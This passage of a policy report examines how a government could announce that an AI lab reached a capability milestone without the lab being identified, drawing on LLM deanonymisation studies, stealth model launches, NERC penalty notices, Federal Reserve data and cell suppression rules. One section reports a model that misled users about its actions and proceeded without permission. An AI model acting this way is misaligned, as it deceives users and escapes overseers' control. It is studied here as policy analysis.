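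The attacker is also less likely to be certain. Narayanan and Shmatikov could trust their two matches because the next-best candidates, out of nearly half a million, fit much less well. Among four labs, one will often fit the clues slightly better than the rest, and it will often be the wrong one. The ratios in the example above were guesses about how newspapers and executives behave, and two sensible readers could disagree about them by a factor of three. This uncertainty gives the lab that reached the milestone some protection, but it also exposes the other labs to false accusations.

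### Searching with language models

Collecting side information used to take days of an analyst's time, which limited it to people with a financial or professional reason to do it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, found that language models can now do similar work for $1 to $4 per attempt. They chose 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the answers could be checked. They removed names, handles and links, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the users correctly, or 67 percent, and got 25 wrong. In most other cases it declined to guess.

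Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts are probably easier to find than people trying to hide. They also ran the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing, which is closer to what a publishing body would do. The agent identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, though the researchers had to judge by hand whether the matches were right.

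A separate experiment matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. With 1,000 candidates, the system matched 68 percent of the profiles while keeping nine out of ten of its answers correct. With 89,000 candidates, it still matched 55 percent. The amount of shared information mattered much more than the number of candidates. When the researchers linked people across film forums on Reddit, the system found 3 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

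Lermen and colleagues argue that the models use the same signals as a skilled human investigator but cost less. Their experiments covered only individuals. A list of nine companies doesn't need a sophisticated search, so the saving would come from gathering the clues. An agent could probably read every job advert, technical report, court filing and conference talk from all nine companies and compare them with the government's statement for very little money. It would also examine each company equally closely, which a person who already suspects one of them tends not to do.

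### Models tested under false names

AI companies often test new models in public under false names, which has produced many examples of outsiders trying to identify an anonymous company. Several of these tests ran on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one interface. OpenRouter's *Stealth* page describes a "stealth model" as one whose provider has chosen to stay anonymous during a preview. Other tests ran on leaderboards where visitors compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

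| Model | Appeared | Maker | Time until known | Leading guesses beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-chatbot | Spring 2024 | OpenAI | Days | OpenAI |
| Pony Alpha | February 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 5 days | Not reported |
| Hunter Alpha | March 2026 | Xiaomi | 8 days | DeepSeek, Zhipu |
| HappyHorse | April 2026 | Alibaba | Days | Not reported |
| Ox Alpha | August 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | About 7 days | Zhipu |

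Outsiders proved the identity of only one of the five without the maker's help. Willison (2024) explains in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* that people already suspected OpenAI when someone sent too many requests and triggered an error message that exposed details of OpenAI's own platform. Such a message would be almost impossible if any other company were responsible, so it is conclusive whatever the reader believed before.

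The guess about Ox Alpha was also right, though it rested on weaker evidence. The model appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026, and Riley's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) found that its maker was still unknown three days later. By 24 August most of the developers discussing it suspected the Chinese lab Zhipu, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), from the Beijing technology site 极客公园 (GeekPark). They had noticed that it split text into tokens (the word fragments a model processes) much as Zhipu's models do, and that its error messages and some of its phrasing were similar to theirs. BigGo Finance's *Mystery 'Ox Alpha' Model That Took Silicon Valley by Storm* (2026) reported on 27 August that the model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash.

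Similar reasoning failed to identify the maker of Hunter Alpha. Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026), a blog post written while the maker was still unknown, gives reasons to suspect DeepSeek. The model had the same knowledge cutoff as DeepSeek's chatbot, and its size and memory matched rumours about DeepSeek's next release, which was overdue. The post also gives a reason to suspect Zhipu, which had earlier released Pony Alpha through the same anonymous account. The maker was Xiaomi, better known for its phones. According to Mentat's *Hunter Alpha*, the misidentification lasted eight days.

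Two mistakes probably contributed. The clues about size, memory and timing would have fitted any company about to release a large model, so their likelihood ratios were close to 1. Many readers also seem to have left Xiaomi off their list of candidates, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. No clue can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero, and the missing lab's share of the suspicion goes to the labs on the list. The same error would help hide a small lab that reached a milestone earlier than anyone expected, and would shift suspicion to a more famous one.

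The times in the table reflect companies' marketing more than outsiders' detective work. GeekPark argues that Chinese companies use anonymous launches to get foreign developers to test a model, publicize it and speculate about its origin. Such a company wants to reveal itself while interest is high. A lab whose milestone is published by a government may want to stay anonymous permanently, and outsiders would have no model to query. Without error messages or tokens to examine, they would have to rely on the kinds of clues that misled people about Hunter Alpha.

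### Recognizing a model by its writing

If the government published a sample of the model's writing, outsiders could examine it for signs of which lab's model wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to models from five companies, collected 11,000 answers from each, and trained a classifier to tell which model had written an answer. The classifier was right about 97.1 percent of the answers it had not seen before, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

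Most of the signal was in the choice of words. Shuffling the words of an answer barely reduced the accuracy, and the classifier reached about 50 percent from the first token alone. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent after another model rephrased or translated the answers, and well above chance even after it summarized them. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, a 2026 paper that extends the question to models that handle images, treats these fingerprints as established.

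A simple statistical classifier can often recognize a model from its anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) examines whether someone could cheat on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by having visitors vote between two anonymous answers. To do so, they would have to recognize the model they wanted to promote. Huang and colleagues collected answers from 22 models and trained a classifier on little more than word counts. With well-chosen prompts, it recognized the target model more than 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Prompts about mathematics or in languages other than English worked best.

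A simpler method was to ask the model who it was. This revealed the family name, such as Llama, more than 90 percent of the time for every model checked. Chatbot Arena already discards votes from conversations in which a model names itself. A publishing body would need to remove such passages from any transcript it published, along with those in which a model mentions its own tools or instructions.

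These classifiers trained on samples from the same models they later had to identify. To identify an unreleased model, an outsider would have to train a classifier on the lab's earlier models and hope that the new one writes in a similar way. Sun and colleagues found mixed evidence that it would. Their classifier picked the right one of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only 59.8 percent of the time, so models from the same family evidently share much of their style. But it distinguished a fully trained Qwen model from an earlier version of the same model 96.8 percent of the time, so a lab can change a model's style considerably by changing its training.

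Suppose the classifier's 97.1 percent accuracy did apply and its errors fell evenly on the other four companies. If it attributed an answer to lab D, the likelihood ratio would be about 134 to 1, enough to raise the probability that D was the lab from 10 percent to 94 percent. Even if the classifier were right only 60 percent of the time among four labs, the ratio would be 4.5 to 1 and D's probability would rise to 33 percent, making the least-suspected lab a leading candidate.

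### Press reports about internal models

Reporters can describe in detail a model that nobody outside the lab has used. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 September 2026, reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The article describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. It also describes the failed tests, in which the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. OpenAI's head of safety systems had given the *Journal* an interview.

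If a government had announced three days later that "an AI developer's unreleased model can complete difficult tasks from start to finish without human help", many readers would have thought of OpenAI at once. Their grounds would have been only moderate, because every frontier lab is working towards such a model and it was a cancelled OpenAI product that had prompted the article. A ratio of 2 to 1 might be fair. If the government had also said that the developer abandoned the release over deceptive behaviour, the ratio would have been overwhelming, since Zeff calls such a decision rare for a major developer.

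OpenAI calls the tendency to act without permission "scope authorization". If a civil servant had copied that phrase from a confidential report into a public statement, the phrase alone could have identified the company to anyone who had read the *Journal*.

A publishing body can check its draft against existing articles but not against later ones, and its announcement might prompt some of those. A reporter who learns that some lab has reached a milestone knows what to ask about and needs to call only a few companies, each with many employees who might know the answer. The labs' responses to these calls also provide clues.

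### Which details give a lab away

The publishing body chooses which details to include in its statement, and some reveal much more than others. The table adds one detail at a time to a statement about lab D, which a reader initially thought 10 percent likely to have reached the milestone. The ratio for the sample of output comes from Sun and colleagues' result for released models. The other ratios are illustrative assumptions.

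| Detail in the statement | Likelihood ratio in D's favour | D's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 10% |
| A field in which D is slightly ahead | 1.5 to 1 | 14% |
| A benchmark that D uses more than its rivals | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| An exact score that D later publishes itself | 50 to 1 | 85% |
| A sample of the model's output | 134 to 1 | 94% |

Defenders need to know which field a milestone is in, even when the field points to one lab, as cybersecurity did to Anthropic after the Mythos announcement. Benchmarks are easier to leave out. Labs choose which tests to report, so a test that only one lab uses can help identify it, just as an obscure film could help identify a subscriber in the Netflix data. A benchmark that a lab built for its own use would identify it immediately. The government could instead describe the task in ordinary language ("found and exploited an unknown flaw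 in a widely used operating system"), which most readers would understand better.

An exact score can reveal the lab later, even if no public source contains the same number on the day of the announcement. Once the lab releases the model and publishes its test results, a reader can match the anonymous score to the named one, just as Sweeney could match a hospital record to the voter list. If the government had written "above 80 percent" instead of "83.7 percent", the results of several labs would probably fit. The lab might never release the model or its score, but the publishing body can't count on that when it writes the statement.

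A sample of output is the detail most likely to reveal the lab, and it is seldom necessary. It might persuade sceptics that the capability is real, but so might a description of how the government checked the result. Having another AI model paraphrase the sample would offer little protection, because Sun and colleagues' classifier also worked well on rephrased text.

Details that don't identify a lab separately may do so together, just as postcode, birth date and sex can together identify a person. If a statement gives a field, a benchmark and a month that each fit two of the four labs, only one lab may fit all three. The publishing body therefore has to test the whole statement as well as each phrase.

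### How a pseudonym links disclosures

A government that publishes regularly might want to call the same company "Lab 1" every time. The public could then see whether one lab had reached several milestones, which matters to anyone worried about a single company pulling far ahead. But readers could also combine the clues from every statement about Lab 1 to work out which company it is.

Suppose the government publishes three statements about lab A over a year, and each contains one independent clue that is twice as likely if the lab is A. A reader starts out thinking there is a 40 percent chance that it is. Without a pseudonym, the reader has to treat each statement separately and puts A at 57 percent each time. If all three statements are about "Lab 1", the clues together favour A by 8 to 1, and the probability rises to 84 percent. Similarly, Reddit users in Lermen and colleagues' experiment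 became easier to identify as they mentioned more films.

A single confirmed identification would then expose the whole series. Narayanan and Shmatikov warn that once someone has linked a piece of data to a real name, any pseudonym tied to that data stops being anonymous. If a newspaper proved that the third statement was about A, readers would know that A had also reached the first two milestones, and that any later statement about Lab 1 was about A. The other labs would also be easier to identify, because readers could rule out A.

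Even a pseudonym can give a clue. If the government numbered labs in the order in which they first reported, a reader who knew that a particular lab had signed up early would suspect that it was Lab 1. Using a lab's internal code name would be worse. A personal blog post about anonymous test models, *stealth models*, points out that companies tend to choose names on a theme, such as the bird names Penguin Alpha and Falcon Alpha used by the coding company Windsurf.

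Using a new label for each statement, or none at all, removes the explicit link between statements. Readers may still connect two statements by their content, especially if the second describes a more advanced version of an unusual ability in the first. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split people's Reddit histories in two, with a gap of a year between the halves. Their system rejoined about a third of the histories, with almost no wrong matches. A few government sentences would provide far less text than those histories did, so the risk here is probably smaller, but it grows with each statement.

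A label that many companies share can mislead readers. OpenRouter lists anonymous models under a common provider name, "Stealth". Some people attributed Hunter Alpha to Zhipu because Zhipu's Pony Alpha had come from the same account, mistaking a shared label for one company's. If the government uses "an AI developer" for every lab, the phrase will reveal no more about a lab's identity than "Stealth" did.

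## Cases in which public bodies withheld names

American electricity regulators, the Federal Reserve and the UK AI Security Institute have all published sensitive facts about companies or their products without naming the companies. None of them described an unreleased AI model, but their records show how long such anonymity lasts, what ends it, and how a public body reacts when it fails.

### Penalties against unnamed electricity companies

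The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, enforces reliability standards for the power grid under the supervision of a U.S. government agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Some standards cover security, including background checks for staff and prompt installation of software patches. When NERC penalizes a company, it files a notice of penalty with FERC. According to FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019), NERC filed its first security notices in July 2010 and from then on withheld the company's name from the public version, with one exception. The exception was a federal power agency that disputed whether FERC could fine it, and the case could not be understood without naming the agency. Every other company appeared as an "Unidentified Registered Entity", often alongside a detailed account of the violation and how the company had fixed it.

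FERC reasoned in 2006 that naming a company with a vulnerable system would let attackers concentrate on it. *Major utilities sanctioned for cybersecurity violations* (2019), a note by the law firm Willkie, says regulators also withheld names because they wanted companies to report their own violations. Supporters of anonymity for AI labs make both arguments.

There were far more candidates than there are frontier labs. FERC's *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed in a lawsuit over the names, counts about 1,500 unnamed entities in 253 case files. Some appear more than once, so there are fewer distinct entities. They range from Duke Energy, with more than seven million customers, to small towns. The filing date did little to identify an entity, because NERC usually filed its notices at the end of the month, in batches of typically 75 to 120.

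On 28 February 2018 NERC filed a notice of a $2.7 million penalty, then the largest for a security violation, without naming the utility. Reporters identified it within weeks as PG&E, the Californian utility. SecurityWeek's *US energy firm fined $2.7 million over data security incident* reports that a contractor had copied the company's data to its own network, where anyone could read it without a password. More than 30,000 records stayed online for 70 days. The notice also mentioned that a security researcher had found the records, and that the company had the researcher delete the data and sign an affidavit.

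That researcher, Chris Vickery, had publicly described an open PG&E database in May 2016. PG&E first said that the data was fake, then admitted that a vendor had exposed its records. Soon after NERC's notice appeared, the trade publication E&E News pointed to PG&E as a suspect, and Vickery told its reporters that he had deleted the data and signed an affidavit at PG&E's request. His count of 47,000 devices did not match the figure in NERC's notice, but the affidavit was such an unusual detail that the difference hardly mattered. Readers could pick out the utility from hundreds of others by remembering which one had recently left a database open for a researcher to find.

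Official confirmation took longer, arriving almost six months after NERC's notice. Michael Mabee, a grid-security campaigner, asked FERC for the name under the Freedom of Information Act on 13 April 2018. FERC refused in May, Mabee appealed in June, and FERC released the name on 24 August. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported it (Mabee, 2018, *PG&E endangered the grid*). In the eight years before 2018, FERC had received no requests for the name of a company in one of these notices.

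On 25 January 2019 NERC filed a notice of a $10 million penalty for 127 security violations without naming the company, Duke Energy, which was identified a week later. The filing included 765 pages of partly redacted evidence, and one passage gave the date and minute when technicians began working on some equipment with the wrong laptops. Sobczak (2019), in *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*, reported on 31 January that the filing's structure pointed to a large holding company with subsidiaries in several parts of the country. Tom Alrich, an independent consultant, agreed that it had to be a huge company and that it owned more than power stations.

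Picking one company out of 1,500 equally likely ones takes about 10.6 bits of information. If a dozen companies fitted Alrich's description, the structure of the filing had already supplied about 7 of those bits, leaving 3.6. On 1 February, Sobczak and Behr (2019) named Duke in *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*, citing "multiple industry sources". The *Wall Street Journal* confirmed the name the same day, according to CIO Dive.

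Neither Duke nor NERC would discuss the case. NERC cited security, since the company had not yet fixed every weakness. E&E News, rather than the regulator, ended up deciding whether it was safe to name Duke. It weighed the same risk and published Duke's name because its sources said the company had improved its security in recent years.

Seven months later, according to *Duke Energy Notice of Penalty Docket Shut Down!* (Mabee, 2019), neither NERC nor the government had acknowledged that the company was Duke. FERC then rejected Mabee's request for the names in notices from January to July 2019, and in November it rejected his appeal. Duke kept formal deniability long after everyone in its industry knew. This may have helped it in court but can have done little for its reputation.

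### The names that stayed hidden

Most of the other companies remained anonymous. Mabee (2022), in *COVERUP UPDATE*, counted 141 names that FERC had released by the end of January 2022 and 1,349 that it had refused to release. Most of the released names came from notices that were many years old. The released names include Duke's, which FERC linked in September 2019 to a $5,000 penalty from July 2010. By then, the information was probably of interest to almost nobody.

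FERC decided case by case whether to name a company. Its staff considered how serious and how technical the violation was, whether the company had fixed it and passed an audit since, how much time had gone by, and whether the name would help an attacker who had already read the public notice. A body publishing AI milestones would need the same test, because the harm a name does depends on what is already public. FERC's reviews were also slow. Even after a court ordered it to process 10 to 15 case files a month, the work took until January 2022, more than three years after the first request.

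The 1,349 refusals do not prove that outsiders were unable to identify these companies, because outsiders often had little reason to try. Many of the penalties were zero, and many notices covered several companies, with an average of about six per case file. A small town's failure to keep adequate logs is also much less newsworthy than a $10 million penalty. Willkie lists only one further large utility, DTE Energy, among the names revealed by April 2019. Subtracting the other two companies' penalties from the three-company total of $12.9 million leaves about $200,000 for DTE, so a company could be identified even without a record fine.

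### How the electricity regulators changed their policy

NERC had made companies easier to identify by changing how it published its notices. Until the end of 2018, it wrote a separate public version of each one. In 2019 it began publishing the confidential version with individual lines blacked out, to follow FERC's rules more closely. The 765 pages about Duke appear to have been among the first in the new format. Redaction leaves in any clue that the censor fails to recognize, whereas the author of a separate summary has to choose each fact to include.

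In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed to reverse the policy. NERC would publish the company's name, the standard it had violated and the penalty amount, and keep everything else confidential. It would file only after the company had fixed the problem. FERC explained that under the existing format a name could come out through a leak, or through "deduction based on seemingly insignificant details", and that an attacker would then have both the target and a description of its weaknesses. If the public notice left out the description, an attacker would learn only the target from it. The staffs accepted that hackers might scan the named companies' systems more often or send their employees more fraudulent emails.

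Naming the organization but withholding the details suits penalties better than milestones. It is useful for customers to know that a utility broke a software patching rule, even without the technical details. If a government named a lab but kept its milestone secret, the public would have reason to worry about the company but wouldn't know what to prepare for.

The staffs did not adopt their proposal. A year later, they concluded in a second white paper that the risks outweighed any benefits of transparency (S&P Global, 2020). According to Mabee, the public has had no data on security penalties since August 2020. FERC still publishes general lessons from its security audits, most recently those of 2026, but readers can no longer see how many companies NERC has penalized or how severely.

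The anonymized notices lasted ten years and ended about two and a half years after reporters first identified a company. The press was only part of the reason. FERC said it reconsidered the practice because of an "unprecedented number" of requests for records, each of which forced its staff to decide whether releasing one more name was dangerous. California's SB 53 prevents disclosure through such requests by exempting labs' reports from the state's records law, but it doesn't stop reporters from identifying a lab through their sources.

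Mabee drew the opposite conclusion from the same events, arguing in his lawsuit that without names "neither the public, investors, Congress nor state regulators" could hold utilities accountable, and that companies would do the minimum unless the public was watching. FERC replied that releasing the names to Mabee would mean releasing them to everyone, including attackers. Both arguments have some force, but the resulting policy gave Mabee less information than the one he had challenged, which suggests that a public body may stop publishing altogether if it can't keep names hidden.

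### Banks that borrow from the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lends to banks that need cash quickly. It does this through a facility called the discount window. Banks worry that others will take such a loan as a sign of trouble. *Understanding Discount Window Stigma* (Ennis and Price, 2020), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, examines this problem, which economists call stigma. If lenders and depositors suspect a bank of borrowing from the window, they may withdraw their money and cause the trouble they feared. The Federal Reserve therefore publishes each week how much it has lent, but not to whom.

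Until 2020 the weekly release also showed loans separately for each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks, which lend to the banks in their own districts. According to Truth in Accounting, a group that studies government finances, analysts could infer from the "Loans" line which district's banks were borrowing heavily. Knowing the district can greatly reduce the number of banks that might be the borrower.

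Suppose a district has 400 banks and its loans rise by $20 billion in a week. A bank has to put up collateral for what it borrows, so a small bank could not account for much of the increase. If only four banks in the district are large enough to have borrowed most of it, the reader can narrow the candidates from 400 to about four, the same number as in the example of labs A to D. A falling share price at one of the four could then make it seem the most likely borrower. The reader could still be wrong that a large bank was responsible, because fifty medium-sized banks borrowing $400 million each would produce the same total.

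A published total of lending hides how many banks borrowed as well as which ones, but most statements about a capability milestone reveal how many developers reached it. For example, "An AI developer has reached the milestone" implies that only one has.

The Federal Reserve stopped showing each district's loans separately in 2020, when it was trying to persuade banks to use the discount window during the pandemic. It kept publishing the national total, and on 19 March the Federal Reserve Board (2020) welcomed a "notable increase" in borrowing that week as a sign that banks were willing to use the window. If thirty banks nationwide could have borrowed $20 billion, and four of them were in the borrower's district, leaving out the district would raise the number of plausible borrowers from four to thirty. Readers who wanted to know whether the banking system was short of cash lost very little.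 A body publishing AI milestones could likewise leave out details that help people identify the lab more than they help them prepare.

The Federal Reserve does eventually name its borrowers. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it must identify each borrower from the discount window about two years after the loan. Emergency programmes follow a different schedule. In March 2023, after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve opened a special lending programme and reported its total use every Thursday. According to BNN Bloomberg (2023), it did not have to name the borrowers until a year after the programme closed, when it would also disclose the amount, interest rate and collateral of each loan. The programme closed in March 2024, so banks had between one and two years of anonymity, depending on when they borrowed.

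Having thousands of candidates probably protected small banks, whose loans are too small to pick out in a national total. It protected large banks less, because a big loan rules out nearly every other bank. With the electricity notices, too, the companies that reporters exposed were among the largest in the industry.

Anonymity did not end the banks' fears either. *Anticipatory discount window stigma* (Schulhofer-Wohl 2024), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, was still examining stigma four years after the district figures disappeared. Banks may worry that somebody will guess who borrowed, that the Federal Reserve will publish the list two years later, or about what their own supervisors will think. Better anonymity would help only with the first worry. Similarly, a lab that hesitates to report a dangerous capability may be more worried about the government that receives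 the report than about the public.

### Unnamed models in the British institute's reports

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released test results for five publicly available language models and identified the models only by colour. Each colour links a model's results across tests, just as the "Lab 1" label discussed earlier would link a lab's milestones.

The next large publication, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, used no labels at all and combined two years of results from more than 30 systems. The institute wrote that it wanted to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The report still dated several milestones, which readers can compare with the labs' public launches. The table lists three of them beside well-known releases from the same period, though the institute did not connect any of these models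 with a milestone.

| Milestone | Date the institute gave | Releases that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Models outscore biology PhDs on open-ended questions | Beginning of 2024 | Google's Gemini Ultra; Anthropic's Claude 3 |
| Models write feasible laboratory protocols | Late 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI's o1; Google's Gemini 2.0 |
| First model completes expert-level cyber tasks | 2025 | OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5; Anthropic's Claude 4; Google's Gemini 2.5; xAI's Grok 4 |

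Only the last of these concerns a single "first model", and it has the vaguest date, a whole year. At least four labs made important releases in 2025, so a reader can learn almost nothing from the date about which lab it was. The institute also wrote only that it *tested* the model that year, which it could have done some time before or after the lab released it.

The date given for the first models that wrote usable protocols, "late 2024", is narrower. The best clues to their names came from the institute's own earlier work. That autumn and winter, it and its American counterpart published evaluations that named the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A reader would naturally start with those two, though the institute may have tested others without announcing it.

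The charts allow finer comparisons than the text. Many of them show the best result so far as a line that rises whenever a new model takes the lead, so a reader can estimate the date of each rise and look for a matching launch. Sometimes only one model will fit, but some launches are too close together to tell apart. If a line rose in early August 2025, for instance, the new leader could have been either GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which came out two days apart.

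Scores on public benchmarks are much easier to match to a lab. One chart uses SWE-bench, an open test of software engineering. Labs and others publish SWE-bench scores for named models, so a reader can often look up which model was ahead at a given time. The biology and chemistry sets, each with more than 280 questions, are private, so outsiders cannot run them on candidate models and compare the results. The institute reported the best biology score only as about 60 percent above the experts' average of 38 percent, or roughly 61 percent. A lab that knew its own score could recognize it in this figure, while a lab with a lower score would learn that a rival had done better but not which one.

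One comparison in the report might help readers identify the two models involved. The institute found that breaking the safeguards of one model took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking those of another released six months earlier. Thirty models make 435 possible pairs, but a reader could be left with only a few after discarding those not released six months apart and those whose newer model was not known for strong safeguards.

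No one has publicly reported identifying the model behind any of these results, and there was little to gain from doing so. The report concentrates on models released between 2022 and October 2025, which anyone could try and whose makers had usually already advertised what they could do. Withholding the names did more to spare the labs an official ranking than to keep anything secret.

If an internal model reached a milestone, outsiders could not identify the lab by matching release dates, as in the table, or by comparing results on public benchmarks until the lab released the model. They would also want the name far more, because they could not learn about the capability in any other way.

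### Why some names came out and others did not

| Case | Candidates | What the body published | Side information | When the name came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E, 2018 | Hundreds of utilities | Details of one data leak | The researcher's public account | Weeks (press); 6 months (FERC) |
| Duke Energy, 2019 | Hundreds of utilities | 765 partly redacted pages | Corporate structure; industry sources | 7 days (press) |
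| Most other utilities | Hundreds of utilities | Notices often covering several companies | Little that interested reporters | FERC refused to release about 90% of names |
| Discount-window borrowers | Thousands of banks | Weekly totals, by district until 2020 | Size and location of banks | About 2 years, by law |
| UK institute's models | More than 30 models in the 2025 report | Results by colour, then overall trends | Release dates; public benchmarks | None reported |

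The number of candidates explains little about why some companies were identified and others weren't. PG&E and Duke were hidden among the same companies, under the same policy, as the utilities that nobody identified. PG&E stood out because there was an earlier public account of the same event, and Duke because it had a huge penalty and a corporate structure that few other companies shared. Most of the names that stayed secret belonged to companies reported in groups or as part of totals, with no public account to match them to.

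Such mistakes would more easily identify a frontier lab, because there are so few of them. Under the assumptions above, the shape of NERC's filing revealed about 7 bits of information about Duke, and it takes only 2 bits to identify one of four equally likely labs.

Shorter statements would have helped PG&E more than Duke. If NERC had written only that a utility had exposed confidential data, readers could not have matched its statement to the affidavit. But several people in the industry already knew about Duke, regardless of what NERC wrote. The same problem applies to a frontier lab's milestone, because the lab's researchers know about it before the government does. An employee could tell a reporter which lab it was, even if the government's careful wording kept strangers from working it out.

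Readers also had more reason to want the name in some cases than in others. Guessing a name in the British report would have told them little that they could not learn by using the models. The small utilities stayed anonymous because few people were interested in them, but reporters worked hard to identify Duke because people wanted to know who had to pay a record penalty. They would want even more to know which company had automated its own research, so a publishing body should expect reporters to try to identify it.

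## Suppressing small counts

California's SB 53 requires the state to aggregate labs' incident reports, but it sets no minimum number of labs that a published figure must cover. Statistical offices have had such minimums for decades because they often publish tables about industries in which a few companies do most of the business. When a table entry, or cell, would expose one of those companies, the office leaves it out. Statisticians call this cell suppression.

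The standard American account of the methods is the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005). The committee has since replaced the report with an online toolkit, but agencies still use the kinds of rules the report describes. The report distinguishes tables that count companies from tables that add up an amount the companies report, such as sales. Publishing a milestone requires a count, but the rules are easier to understand when applied to amounts first.

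### Deciding whether to publish a total

Suppose labs A, B and C tell the government that they give 60, 30 and 10 units of computing power, respectively, to AI systems that do AI research. The government wants to publish the total, 100. It could apply any of the rules below, in which N is the number of contributors, T is the total, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the contributions from largest to smallest.

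| Rule | Withhold the total if |
|---|---|
| Minimum count | N < 3 (or some higher number) |
| Dominance, or (n, k) | x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × T |
| p-percent | T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁ |

The minimum count varies by agency. In 2005, the Internal Revenue Service required three contributors, the National Center for Health Statistics four, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics ten.

A dominance rule stops an agency from publishing a total that comes mostly from one or two companies. The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), which collects production figures from mining companies, combines this rule with a minimum count. According to USGS's *Supporting Statement A*, a 2026 filing about its survey forms, a total must cover at least three companies. No company may account for more than 75 percent of it, and no two for more than 90 percent, unless the companies give permission. The 75 percent limit alone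 would not be enough. If labs A, B and C had figures of 60, 39 and 1, A's share would be within that limit, but B could subtract its own 39 from the total of 100 and know A's figure to within a unit or so.

The p-percent rule measures that danger directly, by how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contributor's figure. In the original example, B subtracts its own 30 from the published 100 and learns that A and C have 70 between them, so it needs to guess C's figure to get A's. The rule assumes that any contributor can already guess another's figure to within 100 percent, so B knows that C has between 0 and 20 units. B can therefore place A between 50 and 70, and its estimate could be wrong by up to 10 units, which is C's contribution.

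The agency then decides how large that possible error has to be. If p is 15, the error must be at least 15 percent of A's 60 units, or 9 units, and the total passes. If p is 20, the error must be at least 12 units, and the total fails. The agency doesn't have to check C's estimate of A's figure separately, because C would have to guess B's larger figure and would be less accurate.

| Test | Requirement | Labs A, B and C | Result |
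|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | At least 3 labs | 3 | Publish |
| Dominance, one lab | At most 75% | 60% | Publish |
| Dominance, two labs | At most 90% | 90% | Publish, just |
| p-percent, p = 15 | Remainder of at least 9 | 10 | Publish |
| p-percent, p = 20 | Remainder of at least 12 | 10 | Withhold |

A total from only two labs fails the rule at any value of p, because there are no smaller contributions to make either lab's estimate of the other uncertain. If A and B were the only contributors, the government would publish 90, and B could subtract its own 30 to get A's exact figure.

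Frontier labs can probably guess each other's figures more closely than the assumed 100 percent, because they buy chips from the same few suppliers and hire each other's staff. A variant called the pq rule lets the agency assume better guesses. If B could estimate C's figure to within 50 percent, it would place C between 5 and 15 units and A between 55 and 65. B's possible error in estimating A's figure would fall to 5 units, and the total would fail the rule even at p = 15.

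The rule can also account for labs that share their figures. If B and C pooled theirs, they could subtract their combined 40 from the total of 100 to get A's exact contribution. Protecting A against any two rivals working together requires at least four contributors, and protecting it against any three requires at least five. Since some of the largest labs have agreed to share information, a publishing body should probably assume that at least two of them might share their figures.

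### Figures that readers can recover

Suppose a government publishes a table of the number of capability reports it received last year, by field and half-year, and withholds one entry because it is too small. Withholding the entry achieves nothing if readers can work it out from the rest of the table.

| Field | January–June | July–December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 6 | Withheld | 7 |
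| Biology | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 16 |

Anyone can subtract 6 from 7 and find that the missing entry is 1. The government therefore has to withhold other, harmless entries too, which is called complementary suppression. Hiding the 6 beside the missing entry isn't enough, because a reader could still subtract 5 from the column total of 6. If the government also hid the 5, a reader could use the 4 to recover the cyber figure for January to June and then the one for July to December. In a table this small, the government has to withhold all four entries and publish only the totals. A reader then knows only that the entry it first withheld lies between 0 and 6.

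In a larger table, a reader may be able to work out a hidden entry even if every row and column that has one has at least two. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gives a fictitious example with four rows and four columns. If a reader adds the totals of the top two rows and subtracts the totals of the middle two columns, all but one of the hidden entries cancel out, and the remaining one turns out to be 1. Only six of the sixteen entries were small enough to need protection, but the version of the table that does protect them withholds nine.

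Agencies use software to choose the extra entries and to check the result. For each hidden figure, the software calculates the lowest and highest values that fit the rest of the table, and the agency looks for pairs that are too close together. It is safer to keep the required gap secret. If readers calculate that a hidden figure lies between 80 and 120, and know that the agency aims for a margin of exactly 20 percent on either side, they can conclude that the figure is 100. The committee advises agencies to say which rule they use but keep the percentages secret, though USGS publishes its own.

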